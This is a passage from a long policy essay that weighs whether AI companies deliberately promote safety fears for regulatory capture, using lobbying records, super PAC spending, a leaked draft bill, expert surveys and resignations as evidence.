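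Another test is whether organisations with no ties to the industry shrink. Funders' budgets mostly suggest that they do not. Astralis, which refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, gave out over $30 million in its first 18 months, and by August 2026 it had raised more than $60 million that year. Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, committed €50 million in September 2026 to a fund whose subjects include the concentration of power. Tallinn's fund, which is interested in speed limits and off-switches, nearly doubled its giving. The companies' joint fund is winding down, but a charitable fund shrank too. According to Manifund, the Long-Term Future Fund gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. Its managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy-related work,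 and a new fund took its place.

The overall growth counts against the simple version of the claim, in which safety work survives only where it pleases the leading laboratories. It is weaker evidence against a subtler version, because most budgets grew in 2026 and even disfavoured organisations can grow in a boom, as the unfriendly ones did in the worked example. The figures also describe funders, whereas selection would operate on the groups they fund. Comparing the budgets of friendly and unfriendly groups of similar quality over several years would settle the question, but nobody has yet published such a comparison. It will be easier to make and more important after spring 2027, when Anthropic's employees can give away their shares.

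## Testing whether companies promote safety concerns on purpose

Funding, hiring and press coverage could benefit the leading companies without anyone planning it. Sacks alleges a plan, so whether his accusation is true depends on what Anthropic's executives expected and wanted.

### What would count as proof of capture

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) says that people allege regulatory capture far more often than they prove it. It compares the usual evidence to a bitter argument between a father and son a few days before the father is murdered. The police should question the son, but a jury shouldn't convict him because of the argument.

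Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who claims capture to do three things:

1. Give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's.
3. Show that the industry intended this shift and acted to bring it about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

The public interest is hard to define. Suppose a safety law delays new AI models by three months. Someone who thinks the models are harmless will see the delay as a harm to the public, and someone who thinks they could help kill a million people will see it as a benefit. These two people could agree about every conversation between Anthropic and the legislators and still disagree about whether Anthropic had captured the legislators. Philip Wallach, quoted in Democracy Journal's *Getting Regulation Right*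 (2015), complains that the word "capture" lets accusers dismiss a policy's defenders as tools of the industry without explaining why the policy is bad.

The requirement to show intent is a reply to George Stigler, the Chicago economist whose 1971 article shaped modern thinking about capture. Stigler thought researchers should deduce a law's real purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss object that almost any law makes somebody better off, so a researcher who looks for winners will always find some. One of their examples is an American rule on cotton dust in textile mills. Once the large firms had complied, they stopped asking for changes, and the economist W. Kip Viscusi presumed that they now valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. He may be right, but the rule might also have lasted through inertia, because American political institutions make any law hard to change, or because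 the public liked it.

Documents can mislead too. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to try to abolish the commission that regulated railways. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising almost nothing. Scholars have quoted the letter as evidence that the railways had captured the commission, but it proves only what one lawyer predicted. If an OpenAI lobbyist wrote in an email that a testing law would put startups out of business, we would know what the lobbyist hoped, but we would still have to find out whether the law had that effect and whether the lobbying helped to pass it.

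Carpenter and Moss admit that such a strict standard will miss some real cases. They also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. In strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement. In weak capture, industry influence makes a rule worse, but the rule still does more good than harm. A critic who wants to repeal a safety law because Anthropic helped shape it needs to show strong capture.

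Their standard covers any rule that an industry bends in its favor, even by quietly asking for a loophole, so a company could completely capture its regulator without frightening anyone. Because Sacks says that Anthropic uses fear to get its way, supporting his accusation also requires evidence that it does.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In the 1970s the economist Bruce Yandle reviewed proposed regulations for the US government. He expected businesses to welcome his efforts to cut their costs, but some were afraid he would succeed. His 1983 explanation has become the standard account of how people with a sincere cause and people with a private interest can support the same rule.

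Many American towns once made bars close on Sundays. Yandle pointed out in *Bootleggers and Baptists* that two different groups supported these laws. Baptists thought it was wrong to sell alcohol on a Sunday. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, were glad to see their legal competitors closed. Regulators were also content, because the law was easy to administer.

The bootleggers and the Baptists never have to meet. The bootleggers didn't invent the Baptists' objection to drink, and the Baptists would still object if there were no bootleggers. If AI safety campaigners are the Baptists and Anthropic is the bootlegger, then Sacks is right that a company lobbies for rules that enrich it, but wrong that the company manufactured the concern behind them.

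Anthropic could also have both motives. A devout bootlegger has religious and financial reasons to support closing bars on Sundays, so we can't tell from his support which one motivates him. His vote on a law that closed the bars and also doubled the sentence for bootlegging would be more informative. For AI, the informative cases are proposals that would reduce the danger but hurt the leading companies, and proposals that would help those companies without making anyone safer.

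### Philip Morris and the tobacco bill

The cigarette maker Philip Morris and several large health organisations supported a bill to let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulate tobacco. We know much more than usual about Philip Morris's reasons because lawsuits had forced the tobacco companies to release millions of pages of internal documents.

McDaniel and Malone (2005) used these documents in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* and found that the company supported regulation as part of an effort to repair its public image, which was hurting its share price, political influence and employee morale. The company hoped that regulation would make it look like a responsible maker of a risky product and improve its position in court. UCSF (2005), the researchers' university, highlighted Philip Morris's own market research, in which 63% of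 the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe that cigarettes can be safe.

The planning had begun while the industry was still fighting the FDA in court. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration* describes an internal 1999 Philip Morris presentation that tracked possible regulation in Canada and the European Union and by the World Health Organization. The presentation called working with regulators "desirable" where scientific questions were still open, such as how to measure whether a new product reduced harm.

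This is good evidence of intent because employees wrote it for one another before anyone knew how the campaign would end. They named the benefits they expected, so readers don't have to infer the motive from the result.

In Carpenter and Moss's terms, the documents are strong evidence of intent and action, but they don't show that the bill shifted regulation away from the public interest. Congress passed a version in 2009. Rivals nicknamed it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because its advertising restrictions would help the market leader stay ahead, but it may still have saved lives. Ruth Malone, one of the researchers, concluded only that any FDA bill acceptable to Philip Morris called for caution.

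The case also fits Sacks's accusation imperfectly, because doctors, rather than Philip Morris, made the public afraid of cigarettes. That happened over several decades and badly hurt the company, which then tried to gain what it could from the situation. The closest AI equivalent would be a company that took advantage of a fear other people had already spread.

### What the companies have lobbied for

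Outsiders have no comparable archive showing why AI companies support safety laws, so the next best method is to compare what the companies say about danger with what they ask legislators to do.

The table gives public positions on four proposals. SB 1047, a Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm and allowed the state's attorney general to sue those that didn't. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are milder laws that followed, with exemptions for smaller developers. Federal pre-emption means Congress overrides state AI laws, with or without a national law to replace them. Andreessen Horowitz is a venture capital firm that invests in many AI startups and in OpenAI.

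| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Federal pre-emption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Lobbied against it, then welcomed it once signed | Supported the final version, but wanted a federal law | In favour |
| Anthropic | Asked for amendments, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed | Supported the final version, but wanted a federal law | Only in exchange for a strong federal standard |
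| Google | Opposed | Left opposition to trade groups | Left opposition to trade groups | In favour |
| Meta | Opposed | Lobbied against it, then called it a positive step | Left opposition to trade groups | In favour |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Criticised | Opposed | In favour |

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, the strictest of these bills and the one most likely to burden a new competitor. Their opposition is evidence against the claim that the leading companies shared a plan to obtain safety rules.

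OpenAI's record is the hardest to explain. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that a government agency should license the most capable models, which would have been a much higher barrier to entry than anything in SB 1047. A year later OpenAI opposed SB 1047. It may have wanted one federal rule rather than fifty state ones, as it said, or it may have changed its mind. A less charitable explanation is that asking for regulation made Altman look responsible and did OpenAI no harm while regulation was unlikely. That would be deliberate capture in the broad sense, since he would have been using safety talk to win trust and attention, but not to keep rivals out.

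Anthropic fits the accusation best. It endorsed SB 53, which requires safety frameworks, when it had already published its own. A former congressional staffer interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues) said that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law so that they avoid new costs while competitors have to catch up. But a company that sincerely thought its practices were necessary would also adopt them first and then ask the government to require them of everyone, so the endorsement is consistent with either motive.

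The critics' positions match their interests just as well. Strict rules on open-weight models would hurt Meta, and rules that deter startups would hurt Andreessen Horowitz. Wei and his colleagues question the sincerity of companies whose accusations of regulatory capture seem self-serving, including Andreessen Horowitz. Anyone who infers Anthropic's motives from its interests should apply the same reasoning to its accusers.

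The available evidence about AI suggests that OpenAI's opposition to these bills was not for show. Wei and his colleagues report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. A company that wanted rules in order to shut out competitors should press for them hardest in private. The possibility that the opposition was for show still isn't absurd, because the tobacco companies resisted regulation in public while they prepared for it in private.

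### Money in the 2026 elections

Companies and their executives also revealed their preferences through political spending. A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. In 2026, two networks of super PACs opposed each other over AI.

Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that Leading the Future favours rapid development and light regulation, which its leaders call crucial to competing with China. The online tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* lists $50 million from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, and $25 million from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It also lists Lonsdale as a backer, though he has criticised people close to Anthropic and at OpenAI for funding the other side of this contest. The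 network says it wants a "national regulatory framework", which NOTUS, a political news site, calls a euphemism for blocking states from enforcing their own AI laws. Attempts to limit state laws had failed twice in Congress in 2025.

Public First supports candidates who favour safety rules. The public radio station WYSU (2026) reported that in February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million contribution to Public First Action, a related non-profit that opposes freezing state laws without adequate federal safeguards. The tracker lists another $30 million from donors the non-profit has not named.

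Leading the Future had more money, but groups that favour safety rules outspent their opponents at first. Fortune (2026) reported that these groups had spent nearly $28 million by late June, compared with $22 million by their opponents. *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (Axios, 2026) reported that Leading the Future had raised over $100 million by then.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analysed the federal filings for The Intercept. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's figures, reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, who had written the RAISE Act. Bores lost, but he told The Intercept that the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue. Leading the Future then became cautious, and by 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on the general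 election while holding $34 million in cash.

In November, the AI super PACs' largest general-election bet failed in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they had backed lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First called the outcome a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. The defeat is not evidence about the companies' intent, either way, since a company can pay for an advantage and not get it.

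Anthropic's contribution shows that it wanted states to remain free to regulate AI and was willing to pay for that, but not why. The amount doesn't reveal the motive either, because $20 million is about 0.03% of a year's revenue at Anthropic's August pace, and a company might spend that much on a principle or on a speculative attempt to hurt its competitors.

Brockman's donation is harder for the critics to explain. If state safety laws protect the leading companies, OpenAI's president gave $25 million to a campaign against laws that protect his own company. He might have misjudged OpenAI's interests or put his political opinions ahead of them. More probably, he expects such laws to cost OpenAI more than they bring in. Meta seems to agree, since the tracker lists two Meta committees on the industry's side, with $65 million they had not yet spent.

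This rules out a shared plan among the incumbents to promote fear in order to get state regulation. Anthropic could still have such a plan on its own. Leading the Future might itself be attempting regulatory capture, if pre-emption would leave the public with weaker protection than it needs. But it plays down the need for safety rules, which is the opposite of what Sacks describes.

### Asking permission to slow down together

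The September 2026 calls to pace development are a better test of the companies' motives, because slowing down would affect profits more than publishing a safety framework does. But an agreement among the leading companies to slow down, which Amodei urged in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, could be illegal because antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to produce less. The companies and their supporters therefore discussed an exemption for cooperation on safety.

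Suppose two laboratories each spend $20 billion a year on training, mainly because each fears falling behind the other. If both cut this to $10 billion, neither loses ground and each saves $10 billion, while their customers wait longer for better models and perhaps pay more for the old ones. A cartel would want this arrangement, but so would two companies that sincerely feared what the next model might do, since neither could safely slow down alone.

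The terms of an exemption would help tell these apart. An agreement about safety needs to cover testing, accidents and the timing of large training runs, but it doesn't need to cover prices or wages, or let the members decide who else may train a model. If the companies asked for those extra powers, or resisted government supervision and an expiry date, the case for deliberate capture would be much stronger. Restraint that a company adopts alone, such as Anthropic's later delay in training its next model, is also informative, because the company gives something up whether or not its rivals follow.

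On 29 September, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The accord binds only its signatories, so it can't keep a startup out of the market. It could benefit the signatories, as Yew and Judge describe, by making compulsory rules look unnecessary. But Meta and Nvidia also signed, and neither has been prominent in warning the public about catastrophe, so companies evidently don't need to spread fear to get that benefit.

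### Anthropic's leaked draft bill

In October 2026 journalists obtained a draft federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices. This is the closest thing so far to the tobacco documents, because it shows what the company asked for when it wasn't addressing the public. It is still a much weaker source, since a bill doesn't show why the company wants it.

The sharpest criticism came from people who want stronger regulation. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who takes the risk of catastrophe seriously, examined the draft and then the reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes that reply at length. Their main disagreements concern three parts of the bill:

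- **Pre-emption.** The draft would have overridden some state safety laws. Cimino said that Anthropic accepts this only in exchange for a very strong federal standard, and that the draft left child protection, whistleblowing and liability under common law to the states. He promised to make the states' role clearer. Mowshowitz replied that the standard in the draft was not very strong.
- **Blocking dangerous models.** The Commerce Department would have had to ask a federal court to block a model, with an independent evaluator's assessment in support. Critics said the burden of proof was too high. Cimino answered that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, and compared it with emergency powers over chemicals and unsafe workplaces. Mowshowitz thinks the government should be able to block the model first and argue afterwards, because some AI accidents could be irreversible.
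- **Risk thresholds.** Critics thought the draft defined catastrophe so narrowly that it would miss serious harm. Cimino said the definition came from California's law and that it was probably time to reconsider it.

Mowshowitz wrote that the court procedure "looks like choosing to prioritize their business interests". Anthropic has an obvious interest in that procedure. Mowshowitz says that in practice the government already blocks models first, and he cites Anthropic's Fable 5 as an example. A developer whose model has been blocked would want a judge involved next time, whatever it believes about catastrophic risk.

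Here, safety campaigners' aims differ from Anthropic's commercial interests, and Anthropic's draft leaned towards those interests on pre-emption and blocking. But replacing stricter state laws and making models harder to block would help every large developer, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. Neither provision raises a startup's costs, so the draft is poor evidence for the strategy Sacks describes. It is better evidence that Anthropic, like other companies, wants less interference with its products than campaigners do.

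Cimino had a plausible explanation for the compromises. Some members of Congress will vote for an AI bill only if it limits regulation somewhere, so a company that sincerely wanted a federal law might offer them pre-emption. Mowshowitz accepts that a draft needn't contain everything its sponsor wants, but he objects to opening negotiations with such a weak text. The draft also left out pacing, the proposal that would burden Anthropic most. Cimino said that ideas like it were too new to put into legal language. We can check these explanations against later drafts. If Anthropic strengthens the federal standard and adds a workable rule on pacing, the explanations will look honest. If it keeps the concessions and never adds a pacing rule, the critics will have a stronger case.

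### Expert interviews and news reports

Two studies looked for capture in AI policy more broadly. In January and February 2024, Wei and his colleagues held 17 interviews with policy experts, including congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Wei's team asked what capture would look like and which channels of influence companies were using.

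| Channel | Interviews that identified it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, such as steering debate towards some risks and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and lobbying | 13 |
| Influence on academic research | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The status of technical experts and executives | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

Most of the interviewees did not think that companies had captured American AI policy. They worried that company influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two were sceptical. One said that developers' products were not yet commercially successful enough for them to bother with creating barriers to competitors. The other said the idea "just simply doesn't apply" when a training run costs a billion dollars, because the expense already keeps newcomers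 out.

Anthropic's revenue in 2026 undercuts the doubt about commercial success, while the argument from training costs has held up better. Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common a practice is, and the experts were giving their impressions of meetings that many of them had not attended. Still, the experts knew the field and worried about corporate influence, and few of them volunteered the story that Vance and Sacks tell.

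Agenda-setting, the channel interviewees mentioned most, fits safety discourse better than barriers do. One interviewee, an AI ethics researcher, complained that attention to generated text and images led people to overlook military and police uses. Others worried that companies' voluntary safety policies would become the starting point for legislation. The former congressional staffer observed that companies can support people who already agree with them instead of paying anyone to change their mind. This is a deliberate form of what Holman and Bruner call industrial selection, and outsiders would find it very hard to distinguish from the accidental form.

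*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites Thomas Metcalf's 2025 article *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture*, which gives three general reasons to expect AI safety rules to be vulnerable to company influence: innovation is fast, companies know far more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. An official who has to set a limit on a model's hacking ability may have nobody to ask except the company that built it, and there may be a new model by the time the official understands the answer. We can't tell from these conditions which way companies will push the rules, since a firm that knows more than its regulator can argue for a rule that burdens its rivals or for no rule at all.

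The largest attempt to count instances of regulatory capture suggests that companies mostly argue against regulation. In 2026, researchers published a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and political donations to hype and "ethics washing", and looked for them in 100 news articles. Seventy-five came from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits and the negotiation of the EU's AI Act, between October 2023 and March 2025. The other 25 came from a collection of articles about capture that experts had assembled. The researchers found 249 instances of the mechanisms, 170 of them in the Reuters articles, and only 11 of the Reuters articles contained none. The most common justifications were arguments against regulation.

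If AI companies usually tried to frighten governments into regulating AI, arguments for strict rules would probably appear near the top of that list. Their absence is evidence against deliberate regulatory capture as a general account of the industry. It is weaker evidence against such a plan at one company, because an unusual strategy at Anthropic would hardly show up in 100 articles about the whole industry.

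The figure of 249 also depends on the readers' judgment and on a broad definition of capture. Two people read each article separately, and before discussing their answers they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles. For 35 articles they had no mechanism in common. They settled the differences by discussion, which is reasonable, but other readers might have settled them differently. The list also counts lobbying as a mechanism of capture whether or not it succeeded or harmed the public, so many of the 249 instances would fail Carpenter and Moss's test.

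News articles are a particularly poor source for detecting a hidden plan. Reporters cover a company that attacks a regulation at a summit, but usually not one that quietly suggests a helpful definition to a legislator's assistant. The sample also ends in March 2025, before California passed SB 53 and before the super PACs, the pacing essay and the draft bill. Finding out whether Anthropic wanted SB 53 because the bill would hurt its competitors would require reading what its policy staff wrote to one another before the company endorsed it.

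## Testing whether sincere belief explains the advocacy

Outsiders cannot read those messages. They can check what the companies' leaders said before they had anything to sell, and what worried people in the industry have given up. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, collects much of this evidence and concludes that the stories about hype, distraction and regulatory capture are all "clearly false". He gives three reasons:

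1. AI experts outside the big companies are just as concerned as those inside.
2. The companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies.
3. If the plots were real, they would be "incredibly dumb".

He argues against a plot, so his reasons apply mainly to deliberate capture. Cardiology became biased through a process that required no plot, and some of his evidence fits that process rather well.

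### Are outsiders as worried as insiders?

Alexander takes the outsiders' opinions from a 2024 survey led by Katja Grace. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the respondents as people who had published at top AI venues, and Alexander adds that most were academics who did not work for a company. More than half put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity, or leave it permanently and severely disempowered, at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

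The wording of the question affects the answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, in which each respondent got one of three versions. The median answer was 5% when the question was about "future AI advances" causing this outcome, and also 5% when it was limited to the next 100 years. The median was 10% when the question was about human inability to control advanced AI causing it. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. The respondents were evidently giving rough impressions. Depending on the version, between 41% and 51% of them put the chance at 10% or more.

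Only 15% of the researchers whom Grace's team could reach in 2023 responded, and worried researchers may have been more likely to respond. Suppose those who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to respond as everyone else. If they made up half the respondents, they would be a third of all researchers, which is still a lot of people for a company to have misled. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this bias by describing the survey vaguely in their invitations and paying people to take part, and they found no sign of a large effect.

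Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the framing of the question and to the survey's links with effective altruism. The survey does have those links, as Grace and her colleagues thank Tallinn, Carlsmith and Coefficient's Alexander Berger for their help. But their respondents were ordinary conference authors, few of whom depend on those people for money.

None of this shows that outsiders are as worried as insiders. To compare the groups, we need separate results for each. Suppose 80% of respondents are academics and 20% work for companies. If 45% of the academics and 70% of the company staff give extinction at least a 10% chance, the overall figure is 50%, even though the company staff are far more worried.

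*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports them separately for a much smaller survey of 111 experts, with a response rate of 10%. Participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Academics | Industry | Safety researchers |
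|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |

Academics and industry staff gave similar answers. Industry staff were slightly more likely to call the risks overstated and slightly less likely to think AGI is too distant to worry about. Fewer than 20 respondents worked in industry, so differences of 0.3 could easily be due to chance. Field's industry group also includes engineers at any company, whereas the accusation concerns a handful of laboratories. The survey does not support the idea that alarm comes from industry, but it is too small to show that the two groups are equally worried.

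The large gap is between safety researchers and everyone else. Field also found that the least concerned participants knew the least about safety research. Of all participants, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. If the sincere-belief account is right, we should expect concern to rise with knowledge, because people who study the arguments find them convincing. But people who are already worried are also more likely to study the arguments, and a survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

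*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) was a larger study that covered more kinds of harm. It surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if present trends continue. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A single severe hurricane can cause financial losses that large, so these are not estimates of the chance of extinction.

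Saeri and colleagues report only pooled answers, so again we can't compare insiders with outsiders. But their experts placed competition between developers and the centralisation of power among the five most severe risks, and held AI developers and governments most responsible for dealing with the risks. If companies had planted these worries to serve their own interests, they would probably have chosen different ones.

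We can also check whether researchers' fears rose when the companies had more to gain from them. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of Grace's survey and made AI a huge business. The average answer to the basic extinction question went from 15.7% to 16.2%, and the median stayed at 5%. On a separate question about AI's long-run effects, the average probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. If commercial interests had been driving researchers' beliefs, these estimates should have clearly risen between the two rounds.

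Researchers' opinions about the speed of AI progress seem to have changed since 2023. That year, 35% of survey respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster progress would. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The questions differ, so the size of the change is uncertain. AI improved greatly between the surveys, which would change the minds of sincere people, but the loud public debate in that period may also have influenced the researchers.

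Some insiders are worried. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition for the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development. We can't tell from the petition how many of their colleagues declined to sign.

These surveys are strong evidence against deliberate capture as an explanation of the whole discourse, because no plan at Anthropic could account for the opinions of a thousand academics. They are weaker evidence against the functional explanation, because a professor can answer "10%" on a questionnaire without warning anyone. Even if thousands of researchers are moderately worried, funders, officials and editors still choose which of them the public hears, and the companies' interests could affect that choice.

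### Warnings older than the companies

People worried about uncontrollable machines long before there was an AI industry. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Amodei's warnings go back at least to 2013. Alexander cites a 62-page record of a discussion on 27 October 2013, in which Amodei and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to campaign about the risk from superintelligence, debated how to deal with it. OpenAI and Anthropic did not yet exist, and Amodei had no job in the technology industry. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race between developers and hoped they could be made to cooperate.

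That year he also hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Hedley outlined a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body resembling NATO. By Hedley's account, Brockman kept coming back to how OpenAI could raise more money. Brockman's and Amodei's later conduct is consistent with this account, since in 2026 Brockman paid for the campaign against state AI laws and Amodei asked the leading companies to slow down together. OpenAI had no commercial position worth protecting in 2017, which weakens the objection Sacks could make that a coalition of laboratories looked like a cartel even then.

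Altman's record is similar but shorter. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a blog post from early 2015, he wrote that an AI might wipe people out without malice while pursuing some other goal. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the passage. OpenAI was founded in December 2015. Altman was already a prominent investor in technology companies when he wrote the post, so it is weaker evidence than Amodei's debate.

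These dates confirm that AI companies did not invent the concern, and they make it hard to believe that Amodei took it up to sell Claude. They also show that the discourse could survive for decades, in a small circle, with no frontier AI company to benefit from it. This is evidence against the claim that it would disappear without that benefit. A critic could still make the weaker claim that the benefit sustains the discourse at its present size.

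Early warnings about AI aren't evidence against later selection. Suppose that in 2013 a hundred people were discussing the dangers of AI. Forty concluded that nobody should build it, and became campaigners or left the subject. Forty thought a careful company should build it first, and the other twenty lost interest. Investors can fund only the people who want to build something. Ten years later, every famous chief executive who warns about AI would be someone who had wanted a careful company to build it first. Each could produce a genuine transcript from 2013 showing that they already held this view, as Morganroth could have done for his views on arrhythmia.

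If commercial interests have shaped safety discourse, they have probably done so mostly by making certain people prominent, not by changing what those people believe. This process may favour sincere people, because someone who believes the warning is more convincing at a Senate hearing than someone who is pretending, and is less likely to be caught contradicting it in an email.

### Would the plot be stupid?

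Most companies do not tell customers that their product might kill them. If Baker is right that such warnings have turned the public against AI, they were a poor way for an executive to seek profit. This is a fair objection to deliberate capture, but not to a functional explanation, which does not require anyone to have planned the warnings for profit.

It is also less decisive than Alexander suggests. Executives do sometimes adopt foolish plans, and investors don't always punish a company for raising alarm. On 30 November 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for a slower industry and stricter regulation, and announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company's shares rose 15.9% that day. The shares had been trading for only eleven days, and other news may have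 moved the price. Still, the rise makes it harder to call an executive foolish for expecting investors to tolerate such an essay.

The argument from stupidity could support a stronger conclusion than the one Alexander draws. If the warnings harm the leading companies more than they help them, the benefit claim is false, and the functional explanation fails too. Showing this would require adding up the gains and losses for each company, not just pointing out that the strategy sounds odd.

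### When a sacrifice is evidence

A sacrifice is evidence of sincerity if a pretender would not have made it. Let C be what an action costs, and let R be the reward for looking concerned, such as trust, recruits or a higher share price. A sincere person also puts some value, V, on reducing the danger or having a clear conscience. A pretender will act only if R is greater than C, and a sincere person will act if R + V is greater than C. The action therefore tells them apart only when

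R < C < R + V

If advocates stand to gain more than they lose, both sincere and self-interested people will advocate, so we can't tell them apart. We should count the losses they expected when they decided, even if things turned out differently.

By this standard, resignations are good evidence of sincerity. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. Alexander reports that the refusal could have cost him $2 million in equity. Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic. Suppose such a person is initially equally likely to be sincere or posturing, and that one sincere researcher in ten would risk $2 million to speak freely, but only one pretender in two hundred would. Once someone has taken that risk, the odds are 20 to 1 in favour of sincerity. The evidence would be weaker if the researcher was already rich or expected a lucrative book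 contract.

Other former insiders share their fears. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a safety non-profit. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that, after Coxon's resignation, Christiano said he now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

What Coxon gave up can only be evidence of his own sincerity, but he also offered testimony about the executives he left behind. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt", and added that many executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than to the press. People faking alarm would express more of it to the press. Coxon is only one witness, but he was criticising both of his former employers in the same thread and had no obvious reason to defend their honesty.

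A resignation is good evidence that the person leaving is sincere, but it also changes the mix of opinions among those who stay. When the most alarmed employees leave, the companies keep those who are worried but willing to go on building, so the sincere opinions of the remaining staff suit the companies slightly better.

### What the six-week delay cost Anthropic

Anthropic's delay is harder to assess. The company postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted this and that the company would use the time to protect the model's weights (the file that makes up the model) and improve its alignment. He called the delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026)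 reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities to projects such as alignment.

Critics who want a much bigger slowdown were unimpressed. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, the non-profit that Kokotajlo founded, that dangerous capabilities would be delayed by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. A six-week wait for the training run can cause a delay of only a few days because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime.

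This estimate is about how much safer the delay makes the world, but a test of sincerity depends on how much the delay hurt Anthropic. If OpenAI gained six weeks and took some of Anthropic's largest customers, the delay would hurt Anthropic badly even if dangerous AI arrived only two days later. The delay would do Anthropic little harm if no competitor gained on it.

The cost is hard to calculate from outside the company. At its August pace, Anthropic earned about $7.5 billion every six weeks, but its existing models stayed on sale, so it gave up far less than that. The loss is a later release and possibly a smaller lead.

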